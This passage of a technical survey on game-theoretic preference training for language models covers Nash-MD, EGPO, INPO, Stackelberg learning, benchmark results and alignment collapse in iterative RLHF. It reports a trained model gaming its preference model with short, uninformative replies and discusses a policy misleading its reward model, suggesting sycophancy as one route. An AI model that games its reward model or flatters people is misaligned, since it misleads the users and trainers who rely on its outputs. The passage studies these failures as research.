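Munos and colleagues state the result with a larger error term, $2\eta^2$. With step sizes $\eta_t = 2/(\tau(t+2))$, they obtain

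$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_T) \le \frac{8}{\tau^2(T+1)}.$$

At $\tau = 0.1$, this bound falls to 0.1 after about 8,000 steps, and at $\tau = 0.01$ after about 800,000. With the error term $\eta^2/8$, both step counts would be 16 times smaller. The bound doesn't depend on the reference policy's smallest probability, which is extremely small for a language model.

In the summarisation experiment, Munos and colleagues fixed the reference's share of the mixture instead of tying it to the step size. A share of 0% is plain self-play, and a share of 100% trains the policy only to beat the reference. With the language model PaLM 2 as judge, policies trained with shares between 12.5% and 37.5% did best, and the 12.5% version beat plain self-play 59% of the time. At 75%, the policy won only 28% of comparisons with RLHF.

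Exact sampling from the mixture is also difficult because it requires a normalising constant over all possible responses. Tiapkin and colleagues left Nash-MD out of their language-model experiments because they estimated that the available implementation would need about 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration, mainly for this sampling.

### Moving the reference

Nash-MD converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game. The equilibrium policy can lose more than half its comparisons to a rival that moves further from the reference. In the rock-paper-scissors game with a 50/30/20 reference and $\tau = 0.5$, the penalised equilibrium is 42/38/20, and a rival that always answers B beats it 61% of the time. Lowering $\tau$ reduces the problem but slows convergence.

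A remedy is to solve the penalised game, make its solution the new reference and repeat. If $\pi_k$ is the current reference, the next policy satisfies

$$\pi_{k+1}(y) \propto \pi_k(y)\,e^{P(y\succ\pi_{k+1})/\tau}.$$

This is the self-play update with $\eta = 1/\tau$, except that the opponent is the new policy instead of the old one. That change reverses the effect of Jensen's inequality. Write $e(y) = \eta\big(P(y\succ\pi_{k+1})-\tfrac12\big)$ and let $Z$ be the normalising constant of $\pi_k(y)\,e^{e(y)}$. Solving for $\pi_k$ and adding up its probabilities gives $1 = Z\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{k+1}}[e^{-e(y)}]$. The average of $e(y)$ under $\pi_{k+1}$ is zero, so the expectation is at least 1 and $\log Z \le 0$. For any equilibrium $\pi^*$ of the game without penalties,

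$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{k+1}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_k) = \log Z - \eta\big(P(\pi^*\succ\pi_{k+1})-\tfrac12\big) \le 0.$$

The divergence therefore does not rise at any value of $\tau$. Near the equilibrium of the example, each round reduces the divergence by about a quarter at $\tau = 0.5$ and by 89% at $\tau = 0.1$, but the game in each round is harder to solve at the smaller $\tau$.

*Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) solves each round with an update that penalises distance from both the reference policy and the current policy. If the step size is small enough, each step shrinks the divergence from that round's solution by the factor $1/(1+\eta\tau)$. Because it is hard to tell when training has solved a round, the method updates the reference after a fixed number of steps.

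COMAL does the same with any solver that works for the penalised game. Liu and colleagues prove that the last iterate converges to an equilibrium of the unpenalised game even if the developer solves each round only approximately. The theorem assumes that some equilibrium gives positive probability to every response the initial policy can produce. This rarely holds exactly, because a language model gives some probability to nearly every string of tokens, while an unpenalised equilibrium excludes responses that lose badly. The proof that the divergence never rises doesn't rely on this assumption.

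Moving the reference also removes the fixed limit on how far the policy can move from its starting point, and that limit protected against errors in the preference model. Liu and colleagues used standard tests to check whether training had damaged Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It scored about the same as before in mathematics and general knowledge, but its score on a reasoning test fell from 66.4 to 63.3.

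Tiapkin and colleagues use a similar proximal-point method, but for stability. They keep the penalty towards the original reference and add another towards a recent policy. The method still converges to the penalised equilibrium, so it doesn't restore the one-half win rate. Their convergence proof for ordinary self-play with a neural network requires $\tau$ to exceed a threshold that depends on the network, and the extra penalty removes this condition. Their practical version, Nash Prox, uses a moving average of the policy's weights as the recent policy.

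### Looking one step ahead

The moving-reference update is hard to compute because it needs the new policy as its own opponent. An extragradient method estimates that opponent with a trial step. It then goes back to the old policy and takes the real step against the trial policy. Zhou and colleagues apply this to the penalised game in extragradient preference optimisation (EGPO):

$$\pi_{t+1/2}(y) \propto \tilde\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta P(y\succ\pi_t)}, \qquad \pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \tilde\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta P(y\succ\pi_{t+1/2})},$$

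where $\tilde\pi_t$ is the same geometric mixture as in Nash-MD. Without a penalty, $\tilde\pi_t$ is just $\pi_t$. The next table compares the three updates in the rock-paper-scissors game, all with $\eta = 2$ and the same starting policy. The figures are divergences from the equilibrium to the policy.

| Step | Self-play | Moving reference, solved exactly | Look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.070 |
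| 1 | 0.091 | 0.053 | 0.054 |
| 2 | 0.120 | 0.040 | 0.042 |
| 3 | 0.151 | 0.031 | 0.034 |

A single trial step gives most of the benefit here. Above about $\eta = 3.5$, the trial policy is too poor an estimate, so the look-ahead method also spirals outwards.

Zhou and colleagues prove that EGPO's divergence from the penalised equilibrium shrinks by the factor $1-\eta\tau$ at every step, provided that $\eta \le 1/(\tau+2N+1)$, where $N$ is the number of possible responses. With a million responses and $\tau = 0.1$, halving the divergence at the guaranteed rate would take about 14 million steps. Noisy estimates of the win rates add an error of $4\sigma^2\log(3N)/\tau$, where $\sigma^2$ measures the noise. With one yes-or-no comparison per response, $\sigma^2$ can be as high as 1/4, which gives an error term of about 149 and makes the bound useless unless the developer averages many comparisons.

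The following table gives the guarantees for exact updates. In every row except the first, they apply to the last iterate.

| Method | Equilibrium reached | Guaranteed rate | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play without penalties | Unpenalised, average policy only | Gap of order $1/\sqrt T$ | Step size of order $1/\sqrt T$ |
| Nash-MD | Penalised | KL at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$ | Shrinking steps |
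| INPO | Penalised | KL of order $1/T$ | Policy stays near the reference throughout training |
| Magnetic Preference Optimization | Unpenalised | $(1+\eta\tau)^{-T}$ within a round, no overall rate | Small steps, periodic reference updates |
| COMAL | Unpenalised | $(1-\eta\tau/2)^T$ within a round | $\eta\le\tau/(\tau^2+0.5)$, equilibrium uses every available response |
| EGPO | Penalised | $(1-\eta\tau)^T$ | $\eta\le1/(\tau+2N+1)$ |
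| Proximal-point self-play | Penalised | Geometric in the number of rounds | Network gradients large enough whenever the policy is far from optimal |

The third row is INPO (iterative Nash policy optimisation), a mirror-descent method from 2024. Zhou and colleagues note that its condition is unverified and not easy to enforce. They also show that EGPO can approach the unpenalised equilibrium if $\tau$ is small and the reference is uniform, but a uniform reference would make a language model produce gibberish.

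### Training on pairs of responses

None of these updates is directly computable for a language model, because each needs a normalising constant over all responses. INPO removes it by comparing two responses, as DPO does. For a pair $(y,y')$, define

$$h(y,y') = \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(y')} - (1-\eta\tau)\log\frac{\pi_t(y)}{\pi_t(y')} - \eta\tau\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')}.$$

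The mirror-descent update is the policy for which $h(y,y') = \eta\big[P(y\succ\pi_t)-P(y'\succ\pi_t)\big]$ for every pair. The developer samples both responses from the current policy, asks the preference model for a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$, and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(h(y_w,y_l)-\tfrac{\eta}{2}\big)^2\Big].$$

This loss has the right minimum even though it never uses the win rates $P(y\succ\pi_t)$. If $y$ beats $y'$ 70% of the time and $\eta = 2$, the target for $h(y,y')$ is $+1$ when $y$ wins and $-1$ when it loses, which averages 0.4. The average targets for different pairs could form a cycle, which $h$ cannot match because it is always a number for $y$ minus a number for $y'$. The best fit of that form averages over opponents drawn from $\pi_t$, which produces exactly the two win rates in the update.

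In practice, training takes only a limited number of gradient steps on each such loss, so errors can build up from round to round. Zhou and colleagues avoid this inner optimization problem by showing that one gradient step on an IPO-type loss equals one step of EGPO if the responses in each pair are sampled uniformly. Uniform sampling would mostly produce nonsense, so they sample from the current policy at a high temperature and allow only the ten most likely tokens at each position. They rewrote Nash-MD in the same way, and the new version beat the original implementation about 70% of the time. EGPO beat the new version only 53% to 56% of the time, so the implementation mattered more than the choice of algorithm.

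*RSPO* criticises pair losses because they control only the ratio of two probabilities. The loss can fall while the preferred response becomes less likely, as long as the other response's probability falls faster. Its method, regularised self-play policy optimisation, fits each response separately:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\Big[\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \eta\big(P(y\succ\pi_t)-\tfrac12\big)\Big)^2\Big] + \lambda R(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

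The developer estimates each win rate from a few sampled responses. The last term, weighted by $\lambda$, can be any suitable penalty for deviating from the reference policy, whereas Nash-MD's mixture works only with the usual KL penalty.

### Benchmark results

| Method and base model | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| COMAL, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Preference model used in training | Beats iterated IPO 60.2% of the time, INPO 64.2% |
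| COMAL, Qwen2.5-7B | Preference model used in training | Beats iterated IPO 56.9%, INPO 57.9% |
| EGPO, Gemma-2-2B | Preference model used in training | Beats Magnetic Preference Optimization 51% to 53% |
| Nash Prox, Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-27B, not used in training | Beats online DPO 53.4%, online IPO 56.3% |
| RSPO, Mistral-7B | AlpacaEval 2 | Scores 35.4%, against 28.5% for unpenalised self-play |

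When the judge is also the training signal, a high win rate shows that the algorithm optimised its objective well, but it doesn't show that people would prefer the answers. On AlpacaEval with GPT-4 as judge, COMAL scored 53.5% to INPO's 51.6% on Llama and 42.2% to INPO's 39.8% on Qwen, but scored slightly below iterated IPO on Qwen.

The Llama comparison also mixes two changes, because COMAL moved its reference every six rounds and switched to much smaller steps after the sixth. INPO and iterated IPO deteriorated sharply after the sixth of 18 training rounds, so Liu and colleagues compared the best checkpoints from those methods with COMAL's final one. The Qwen runs are a cleaner test of moving the reference because all methods used the same step size throughout.

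The experiment's preference model was an equal mixture of two Bradley-Terry reward models, which cannot produce a majority cycle because one response beats another exactly when the sum of its two rewards is higher. The experiment therefore tests stability over long training but provides little evidence about cyclic preferences. The step size was also far above the theoretical limit. The main setting was $\eta = 500$ with $\tau \approx 0.0007$, while the theorem for each round would allow a step of at most about 0.0013. The real steps are smaller than $\eta$ suggests because training doesn't fully minimise each loss, but the theorem's convergence rate still doesn't describe these runs.

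RSPO's results support keeping a penalty. Unpenalised self-play on Mistral-7B started to deteriorate after the third round, and its best AlpacaEval score in nine rounds was 29.2%. With the penalty, the model reached 35.4% in three rounds and gave more varied answers to the same prompt. The penalty added 4.9 points for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 1.3 for Gemma-2-2B. The researchers tuned the type and weight of the penalty for each base model and compared settings on the same benchmark, so selection may explain part of the gains.

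The 99.9% confidence intervals in the Nash Prox experiment are about ±1.7 points, so both wins are clear. Online DPO, which isn't designed to solve the game, still beat online IPO, which is, in 52.8% of comparisons.

### Exploration

These convergence theorems assume that the algorithm can find out the win rate of every response. In training, it learns only about the responses it samples. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, construct a game in which INPO makes no useful progress, with probability at least $1-\delta$, as long as

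$$4n(T+1) \le \delta\, e^{1/(4\tau)},$$

where $n$ is the number of samples per round. At $\tau = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, about 900 million samples could leave the duality gap above a fixed constant. Because the equilibrium can change the odds between two responses by a factor of up to $e^{1/\tau}$, a response too rare to appear in any sample may be an important part of it.

Their algorithm adds an imitation term to INPO, computed on the policy's own recent responses, which keeps each update small. It also adds an explorer, a second policy chosen to produce the responses about which the existing comparisons provide the least information. The guarantee has no exponential dependence on $1/\tau$, but round $t$ requires on the order of $t^3$ comparisons, or about a million in round 100. The version for language models replaces the search for an explorer with an approximation that requires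 less computation.

Nan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct three times with each setting and scored it on AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4 Turbo as judge. The best explorer setting averaged 47.9% (standard deviation 1.5 points across runs), and the best INPO setting averaged 45.8% (standard deviation 0.5). INPO was slightly ahead at the default step size. At eight times that size, it fell to 26.8%, below the model's 28.6% before this training, while the explorer version reached its best score. The imitation term alone could explain the stability at large steps, and this comparison doesn't separate its effect from that of exploration. The training preferences came from a single reward model, so they contained no cycles.

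### Solving the game without training

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and solve a small game for each prompt. In *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) draw $N$ responses from the model and use a preference model to compare every pair. Their first method, Best-of-Nash, finds the equilibrium over those $N$ responses by linear programming and samples the answer from it. Their second, Nash Mirror Descent, runs a self-play algorithm on the same table of comparisons and returns the average policy. Averaging takes almost no compute here because each policy is a list of $N$ probabilities.

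With 64 samples, both methods need 2,016 comparisons per prompt. Hosseini and colleagues tested them on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash compared each answer with a reference answer from the dataset, and a draw counted as half a win.

| Method | TLDR (summaries) | HelpSteer2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary response | 62.9% | 44.1% | 23.9% |
| Best-of-Nash | 73.5% | 68.8% | 48.8% |
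| Nash Mirror Descent | 73.1% | 67.8% | 46.7% |

On summaries, both methods matched the same model fine-tuned with DPO. The tests used only 100 prompts from each dataset, but the gains on the last two datasets are too large to be sampling error. Much of the improvement may come from having 64 responses to choose from, a benefit that picking the response with the highest reward would also have.

The guarantee depends on the preference model's root-mean-square error $\varepsilon$ on pairs from the base model, and on a coverage number $C$, which equals one divided by the probability of the rarest response. The duality gap is at most $3\varepsilon C$ for Best-of-Nash and $5\varepsilon C$ for Nash Mirror Descent, if the number of samples $N$ is at least $4C\log(2/\varepsilon)$. With ten equally likely responses and an error of 0.02, the bound for Best-of-Nash is 0.6 and holds with at least 185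 samples. For the full range of a language model's responses, $C$ is so large that the bound is vacuous. Hosseini and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the product $\varepsilon C$ by more than a constant factor in the worst case. With a scalar reward, the best possible error grows only with the square root of the coverage of the policy the developer wants to match.

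## Games in which one player moves first

In most of the games so far, the value is the same whichever player commits first, because the payoff meets the conditions of the minimax theorem. The order of moves matters if the payoff fails those conditions, if one player sees what the other has done before choosing, or if the players' aims are not exactly opposed. Seeing the other player's action is a bigger advantage than knowing their strategy. In Pick-a-Hand, Chooser is guaranteed an average of 2/3 of a coin even if Hider knows her probabilities, but she gets nothing if he sees which hand she has picked before he hides the coins.

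A game with a fixed order of moves is called a Stackelberg game, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who described such games in 1934. The leader commits to a strategy first, and the follower responds. At a Stackelberg equilibrium, the follower plays its best response, and the leader's strategy is the one that does best given how the follower will respond. Unlike at a saddle point, the leader might still gain by switching strategies if the follower could not react.

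Researchers have proposed both zero-sum and non-zero-sum Stackelberg games for RLHF. In a zero-sum game, the follower's best response is also the worst one for the leader, so a leader that plays its equilibrium strategy gets at least its equilibrium payoff whatever the follower does. In other games, the leader could get much less than its equilibrium payoff if the follower doesn't respond as predicted.

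| What moves first | What responds | Zero-sum? |
|---|---|---|
| A policy, by giving a response | A second policy that sees the response and tries to beat it | Yes |
| A policy, by generating training data | A reward model refitted to judgements of those data | No |
| A designer, by choosing a reward function | A policy trained on that reward | No |
| A reward model | A policy that looks for the model's largest error | Yes |

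### A follower that sees the response

In Nash learning, the rival policy answers the prompt without seeing the first policy's response. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2026), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, let the rival see it. The leader $\pi$ draws a response $y$, and the follower draws a reply $y'$ from a distribution $\omega(\cdot \mid y)$ that depends on $y$. For one prompt, the game is

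$$\max_\pi\min_\omega\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\omega(\cdot\mid y)}P(y\succ y') + \tau'\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\omega(\cdot\mid y)\,\|\,\omega_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid y)\big)\Big] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

For each $y$, the follower faces an ordinary RLHF problem whose reward is the probability of beating $y$. Its solution does not depend on the leader's policy:

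$$\omega^*(y'\mid y) \propto \omega_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid y)\,e^{P(y'\succ y)/\tau'}.$$

Substituting this into the game leaves the leader with an ordinary RLHF problem too. Its reward is the soft minimum of its win probability over the follower's replies:

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\tau}, \qquad r(y) = -\tau'\log\sum_{y'}\omega_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid y)\,e^{-P(y\succ y')/\tau'}.$$

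Unlike the Nash policy's formula, these two formulas can be solved one after the other. Pásztor and colleagues use them to prove that the equilibrium is unique. Their version of the leader's reward leaves out the follower's penalty, but the equilibrium is still unique after correcting this.

The payoff is concave in $\pi$ and convex in $\omega$, so this Stackelberg equilibrium is also a saddle point. Announcing $\omega$ before $\pi$ would therefore change nothing, and the follower's only advantage comes from seeing $y$.

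### The leader and the Nash policy on a cycle

Suppose 40% of people rank three responses in the order A, B, C; 35% in the order B, C, A; and 25% in the order C, A, B. Then A beats B 65% of the time, B beats C 75% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. Without penalties, the follower answers A with C, B with A, and C with B. The leader wins 40% of the time with A, 35% with B, and 25% with C, so it always chooses A.

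| | Nash policy | Stackelberg leader |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of A, B, C | 50%, 20%, 30% | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| Lowest win rate against a rival that cannot see the response | 50% | 40% |
| Lowest win rate against a rival that can see it | 34.5% | 40% |

Each policy is better against the rival it was designed for. Mixing doesn't help the leader, because the follower sees the leader's actual response before replying. The leader can therefore always give the same answer, which Pásztor and colleagues regard as an advantage where consistency matters. But that answer can be as sensitive to small changes in the population as a reward maximiser's. If the first two groups swapped sizes, the leader would switch from always giving A to always giving B. A penalty makes this change more gradual. With a uniform reference, $\tau = 0.1$ and an unpenalised follower, the leader gives A 55% of the time,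 B 33% and C 12%.

The leader can also choose a response that loses to every other. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a 65% win rate, while 45% of people rank a fourth response, D, first and 55% rank it last. The worst win rate is 35% for each of A, B and C but 45% for D, so the leader always answers D, whereas the Nash policy never does.

The follower is also useful after training, because a user who dislikes the first answer can ask it for another. If the three groups in the first example are equally large, a user who samples repeatedly from the Nash policy has a 56% chance of seeing their favourite within two tries and a 70% chance within three. If the leader gives the first answer and the follower gives the rest, the chances are 67% and 100%, since the follower moves through the whole cycle. Sampling from the Nash policy without repeats would do equally well here,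 but with a language model it is hard to detect when two differently worded answers are the same.

### Training the two roles

Pásztor and colleagues train one model for both roles. For the follower's role, the prompt contains the original request, the leader's response and an instruction to improve that response. At each step the model generates a response in each role, and a preference model compares them. StackelbergGDA then updates the leader with a gradient step that increases the payoff and the follower with a larger step that decreases it, so that the follower keeps up with the leader's changes. The known convergence guarantee applies to the average of all the policies from the run, not the last one, and only when the probabilities are updated directly rather than through a neural network.

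In the main experiments, the preference model combined five reward models, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, simplicity and brevity. The probability that one response beats another was the share of the five models that scored it higher. For 57% of prompts, the majority preferences among 20 responses contained at least one cycle, so these experiments test cyclic preferences much more directly than most of the work on Nash learning. The table gives win rates for Qwen2.5 models of three sizes, judged by the same preference model.

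| Base model | Nash-MD against base | Leader against base | Follower against base | Leader against Nash-MD | Follower against Nash-MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 72.1% | 73.4% | 80.0% | 50.3% | 59.4% |
| 1.5B | 79.1% | 70.7% | 81.3% | 37.7% | 51.1% |
| 3B | 80.1% | 68.1% | 82.1% | 36.2% | 49.3% |

The leader tied with Nash-MD at the smallest size and clearly lost at the larger ones. These losses are consistent with the theory, since only the Nash policy is trained to win half its comparisons against rivals that cannot see its response. The leader was also still improving when training stopped. The follower roughly matched Nash-MD at the larger sizes but needed two generations to do so.

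The smallest follower also improved other models' answers. Under simulated human preferences, its revisions beat the originals 80% of the time for the base model's answers and 60% of the time for Nash-MD's. When Nash-MD received the same instruction to improve its own answers, its revisions won only 49% of the time, so revising well seems to require training.

Neither equilibrium protects against a poor preference model. With equal step sizes for the two roles, the 1.5-billion-parameter leader and follower both beat the base model 85% of the time, the best result at that size. They did so by answering every prompt with a short, uninformative request for more details, which scored well on brevity and simplicity.

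In a larger test, Pásztor and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a 70-billion-parameter model as judge. The trained model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 8.8% to 35.0% when it answered first, as leader, and to 44.6% when it revised the answer, as follower. A DPO model trained from the same starting point reached 33.4%. On IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions, revision lowered the score from 71.7% to 61.9%, while the DPO model scored 75.2%.

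### When the reward model learns from the policy

Developers often run RLHF in rounds. They collect judgements of the current policy's responses, refit the reward model, and train the policy again. This keeps the reward model accurate on the responses the policy now gives. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, treat the policy as the leader and the reward model as the follower. The policy maximises its score while the reward model minimises its prediction error, so the game is not zero-sum.

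A small example shows how this can fail. Suppose the policy chooses only the length $y$ of its answer, and true quality is $y(4-y)$, which is highest at $y = 2$. The reward model can only score an answer as its length times a weight $w$, and a penalty of $\tau y^2/2$ replaces the KL divergence. Refitting the reward model to answers of length $y$ gives $w = 4-y$.

Ordinary training treats $w$ as fixed, so the gradient of the policy's objective $wy-\tau y^2/2$ is $w-\tau y$. If the developer takes small steps and refits $w$ after each one, training settles where $4-y = \tau y$. But lengthening the answer by one unit also lowers the refitted weight by one, which reduces the objective by $y$. With this effect included, the gradient is $4-2y-\tau y$.

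| $\tau$ | Ordinary training: length, true quality | With the extra term: length, true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.20, 2.56 | 1.78, 3.95 |
| 0.05 | 3.81, 0.73 | 1.95, 4.00 |

In every case, the reward model scores the policy's actual answer correctly. Under ordinary training, however, it wrongly predicts that a longer answer would be better, and refitting it on the same kind of answer never corrects this error. Gauthier and colleagues call this kind of failure alignment collapse, and prove that a linear reward model leads to a similar overshoot when true quality has a single sharp peak.

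For the general case, let $\theta$ and $\phi$ be the parameters of the policy and the reward model, $J$ the policy's objective and $L$ the reward model's loss. If $\phi^*(\theta)$ is the refitted reward model, the full gradient of $J(\theta,\phi^*(\theta))$ is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta} \;-\; \frac{\partial J}{\partial\phi}\Big[\frac{\partial^2L}{\partial\phi^2}\Big]^{-1}\frac{\partial^2L}{\partial\phi\,\partial\theta}.$$

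Standard RLHF uses only the first part. The second, which the paper calls the parameter-steering gradient, measures how a change in the policy alters the refitted reward model and therefore the policy's score. Including it is equivalent to adding a correction to each response's reward. The correction is the effect that training the reward model on that response would have on the policy's average score. If the reward model overrates a response, training on it usually lowers the scores of similar responses, so the correction is negative.

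A policy that accounts for its effect on the reward model might also gain by misleading it. It cannot gain this way if the reward model minimises squared error without regularisation and can add a constant to every score, because the model's errors on the policy's responses then average to zero. The policy's average score after refitting equals its average true quality, so the policy can raise one only by raising the other. When the reward model is fitted to comparisons, the constant cancels and the two averages can differ. Gauthier and colleagues note that a response earns a bonus if it pushes the reward model to overrate it, and suggest that sycophancy, telling people what they want to hear, could be a way of exploiting this.

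### Foresighted training and its evidence

The proposed remedy, foresighted policy optimisation, adds the missing correction to the policy's objective. The exact version requires inverting a matrix with one row for every reward-model parameter, so Gauthier and colleagues replace the matrix with the identity and consider only each response's effect on its own score. For squared error, the correction becomes

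$$-\big(r_\phi(y)-U(y)\big)\,\big\|\nabla_\phi r_\phi(y)\big\|^2,$$

where $U(y)$ is true quality. A developer does not know $U$, so a second version uses the change in the response's score between the last two reward models. If the latest update lowered the score, the response was probably overrated.

The derivation assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards in every direction. In a simulation with a small neural network, this assumption failed at all 81 points the researchers checked. Even so, the simplified correction pointed in nearly the same direction as the one using the full matrix, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96.

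In the same simulation, ordinary training drifted away from the best response, while training with the known-quality correction reached it. Widening the reward model's layers from 32 to 256 units largely removed the problem without any correction, and keeping all past training data helped substantially. Collapse therefore seems to require a reward model that is too simple for the task or that forgets earlier data, and the forgetting is easy to avoid.

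The language-model experiment used Llama-3.2-1B as the policy and trained only the final layer of the reward model. A frozen copy of the initial model simulated the labeller by preferring responses it gave higher probability. In each of 500 rounds, the policy generated eight short candidates and learned from the highest-scoring one. Qwen3.5-9B then compared the trained models' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

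| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction using the labeller's preferences, against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 |
| Correction using successive reward models, against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 |

The first correction consults the simulated labeller about all eight candidates. A developer with that information could train on the labeller's favourite, a baseline the experiment doesn't include. The second correction is the one a developer could use. Its advantage is significant at the 5% level in the paper's one-sided test ($p = 0.029$) but would narrowly miss that level in a two-sided test. The evidence for language models is still weak, because each method had only one training run and the labeller's preferences had little to do with truthfulness.

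### Reward design as the leader's problem

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, reverse the order. A designer who knows the user's utility $u(y)$ moves first and chooses a reward $r$, then the policy maximises $r$ minus the KL penalty. Setting $r = u$ does not always give the user the highest average utility. Suppose the reference model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10%, and the user values them at 1 and 2. With $\tau = 1$, setting $r = u$ raises the neutral answer's share only to 23%, for an average utility of 1.23. Rewards of 0 and 3 raise it to 69%, for an average of 1.69.

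Wang and colleagues restrict rewards to between 0 and $B$ to prevent unlimited exaggeration. They prove that the best reward is then $B$ for every response whose utility is above a threshold and 0 for every response whose utility is below it. The threshold equals the average utility of the resulting policy.

The gain comes from moving further from the reference policy. In the example, the KL divergence rises from 0.07 to 1.00, and truthful rewards with $\tau = 1/3$ would give exactly the same policy. In general, no reward gives higher average utility than the truthful one at the same KL divergence, because the ordinary RLHF solution already maximizes average utility at that divergence. The threshold reward is optimal when the limit is instead on how much training can change the ratio between two responses' probabilities.

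The game also treats the learned reward as the user's true utility, so exaggerating that reward also exaggerates its errors. The experiments used a smoothed threshold to guide generation without retraining. GPT-4 rated answers from the shaped rewards at least as good as those from unshaped rewards 67% of the time. That figure counts ties as successes, so it doesn't show how often the shaped rewards gave better answers.

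### The policy as the adversary

In a zero-sum alternative, the reward model moves first and the policy is the adversary. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, developed this game for learned simulators, which a policy can exploit in much the same way as a reward model. For RLHF, they propose choosing the learned reward $\hat r$ to solve

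$$\min_{\hat r}\max_\pi\;\big|\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r]\,\big|,$$

where $r$ is the true reward. If the largest gap is $\varepsilon$, the policy that maximises $\hat r$ has a true reward within $2\varepsilon$ of the best possible, since its own score can be too high by $\varepsilon$ and the best policy's too low by $\varepsilon$.

This guarantee is hard to meet. If the policy can give any response, the largest gap equals the largest error on any single response, including nonsense that no trained model would produce. Restricting the adversary to policies near the reference would make the goal more realistic, but the guarantee would then cover only those policies.

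Dann and colleagues tested the approach on simulated control tasks and left language models to future work. In this method, a policy that seeks out the simulator's errors decides where to collect more data. In five environments, the method reduced prediction error in the regions with the most abrupt dynamics by factors of 1.55 to 2.20. In a separate test on four tasks, policies trained entirely inside the method's simulators came close to the best real performance, while policies trained in conventionally learned simulators failed on three of the four.

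Finding errors is harder in RLHF because only people can reveal the true reward. Dann and colleagues suggest using the usual iterative loop, but it doesn't give the adversary's best response in their game. A policy that maximises the learned reward produces overrated responses but can miss underrated ones. If two responses have true rewards of 0.5 and 1 but learned rewards of 0.5 and 0.2, the policy learns to produce the first, people confirm that its score is correct, and the loop may never correct the second's score.

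## From the theorem to a trained language model

A saddle-point guarantee applies to the exact solution of a game with known payoffs. In practice, a developer trains an imperfect neural network against an imperfect adversary, and the payoffs come from a judge trained on a limited number of comparisons. Each of these differences weakens the guarantee.

### From a table to a network

The minimax theorem treats a policy as a table with a free entry for every prompt-response pair. Training instead changes the weights of a network, and one weight affects many entries. A payoff that is concave in the table may not be concave in the weights.

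For example, suppose a response has two tokens, each $a$ or $b$, and a limited model picks both independently with the same probability $p$ of $a$. The adversary chooses between two conditions. One gives a reward of 1 only for $aa$, and the other gives a reward of 1 only for $bb$. All other rewards are 0. An unrestricted table of response probabilities could give $aa$ and $bb$ probability 1/2 each, which guarantees an expected reward of 1/2. The limited model gets $p^2$ in the first condition and $(1-p)^2$ in the second, so the most it can guarantee is 1/4, at $p = 1/2$. If the adversary has to commit first, it weights the conditions equally, and the model gets 1/2 by always writing $a$. The max-min is 1/4 and the min-max is 1/2, so there is no saddle point.

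A strong enough KL penalty restores the saddle point. The payoff has second derivative 2 in $p$, and a penalty towards the uniform policy lowers this by at least $8\tau$, so the saddle point exists exactly when $\tau \ge 1/4$. Tiapkin and colleagues' convergence proof for ordinary self-play with a network has a similar threshold. Real language models avoid this failure because they choose each token after seeing the previous ones. But they share weights across prompts, which can cause the same problem.

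Gradient training often works anyway. In *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025) attribute this to hidden convexity, meaning that the game is convex-concave in the networks' outputs though not in their weights. This helps only if small changes to the weights can move the outputs in every direction, and training can destroy that property. They prove that sufficiently wide two-layer networks with random initial weights keep the property during training, and that alternating gradient steps reach an approximate saddle point.

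The required width is proportional to $n^3/d$, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $d$ is the input size. With 26,000 examples, the number of seed requests in Self-RedTeam, and $d = 4{,}096$, this comes to about 4 billion units in one layer, ignoring constant factors. The proof also assumes that the penalties have bounded curvature, but the curvature of a KL penalty grows without limit as a probability approaches zero. The theorem helps explain why gradient training succeeds, but it doesn't cover a language model in preference training.

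The earlier lower bound on a policy's raw payoff still holds for a trained policy $\hat\pi$ far from equilibrium if we replace $V$ with the policy's value against the worst adversary, $W(\hat\pi) = \min_q J(\hat\pi,q)$. However, $W(\hat\pi)$ is no longer guaranteed to be close to the best achievable value.

### Adversaries weaker than the worst case

To find $W(\hat\pi)$, the developer needs the best response $q_{\hat\pi}$ among all possible adversaries. A trained adversary $\tilde q$ gives an overestimate, by the same identity that turned the duality gap into a distance:

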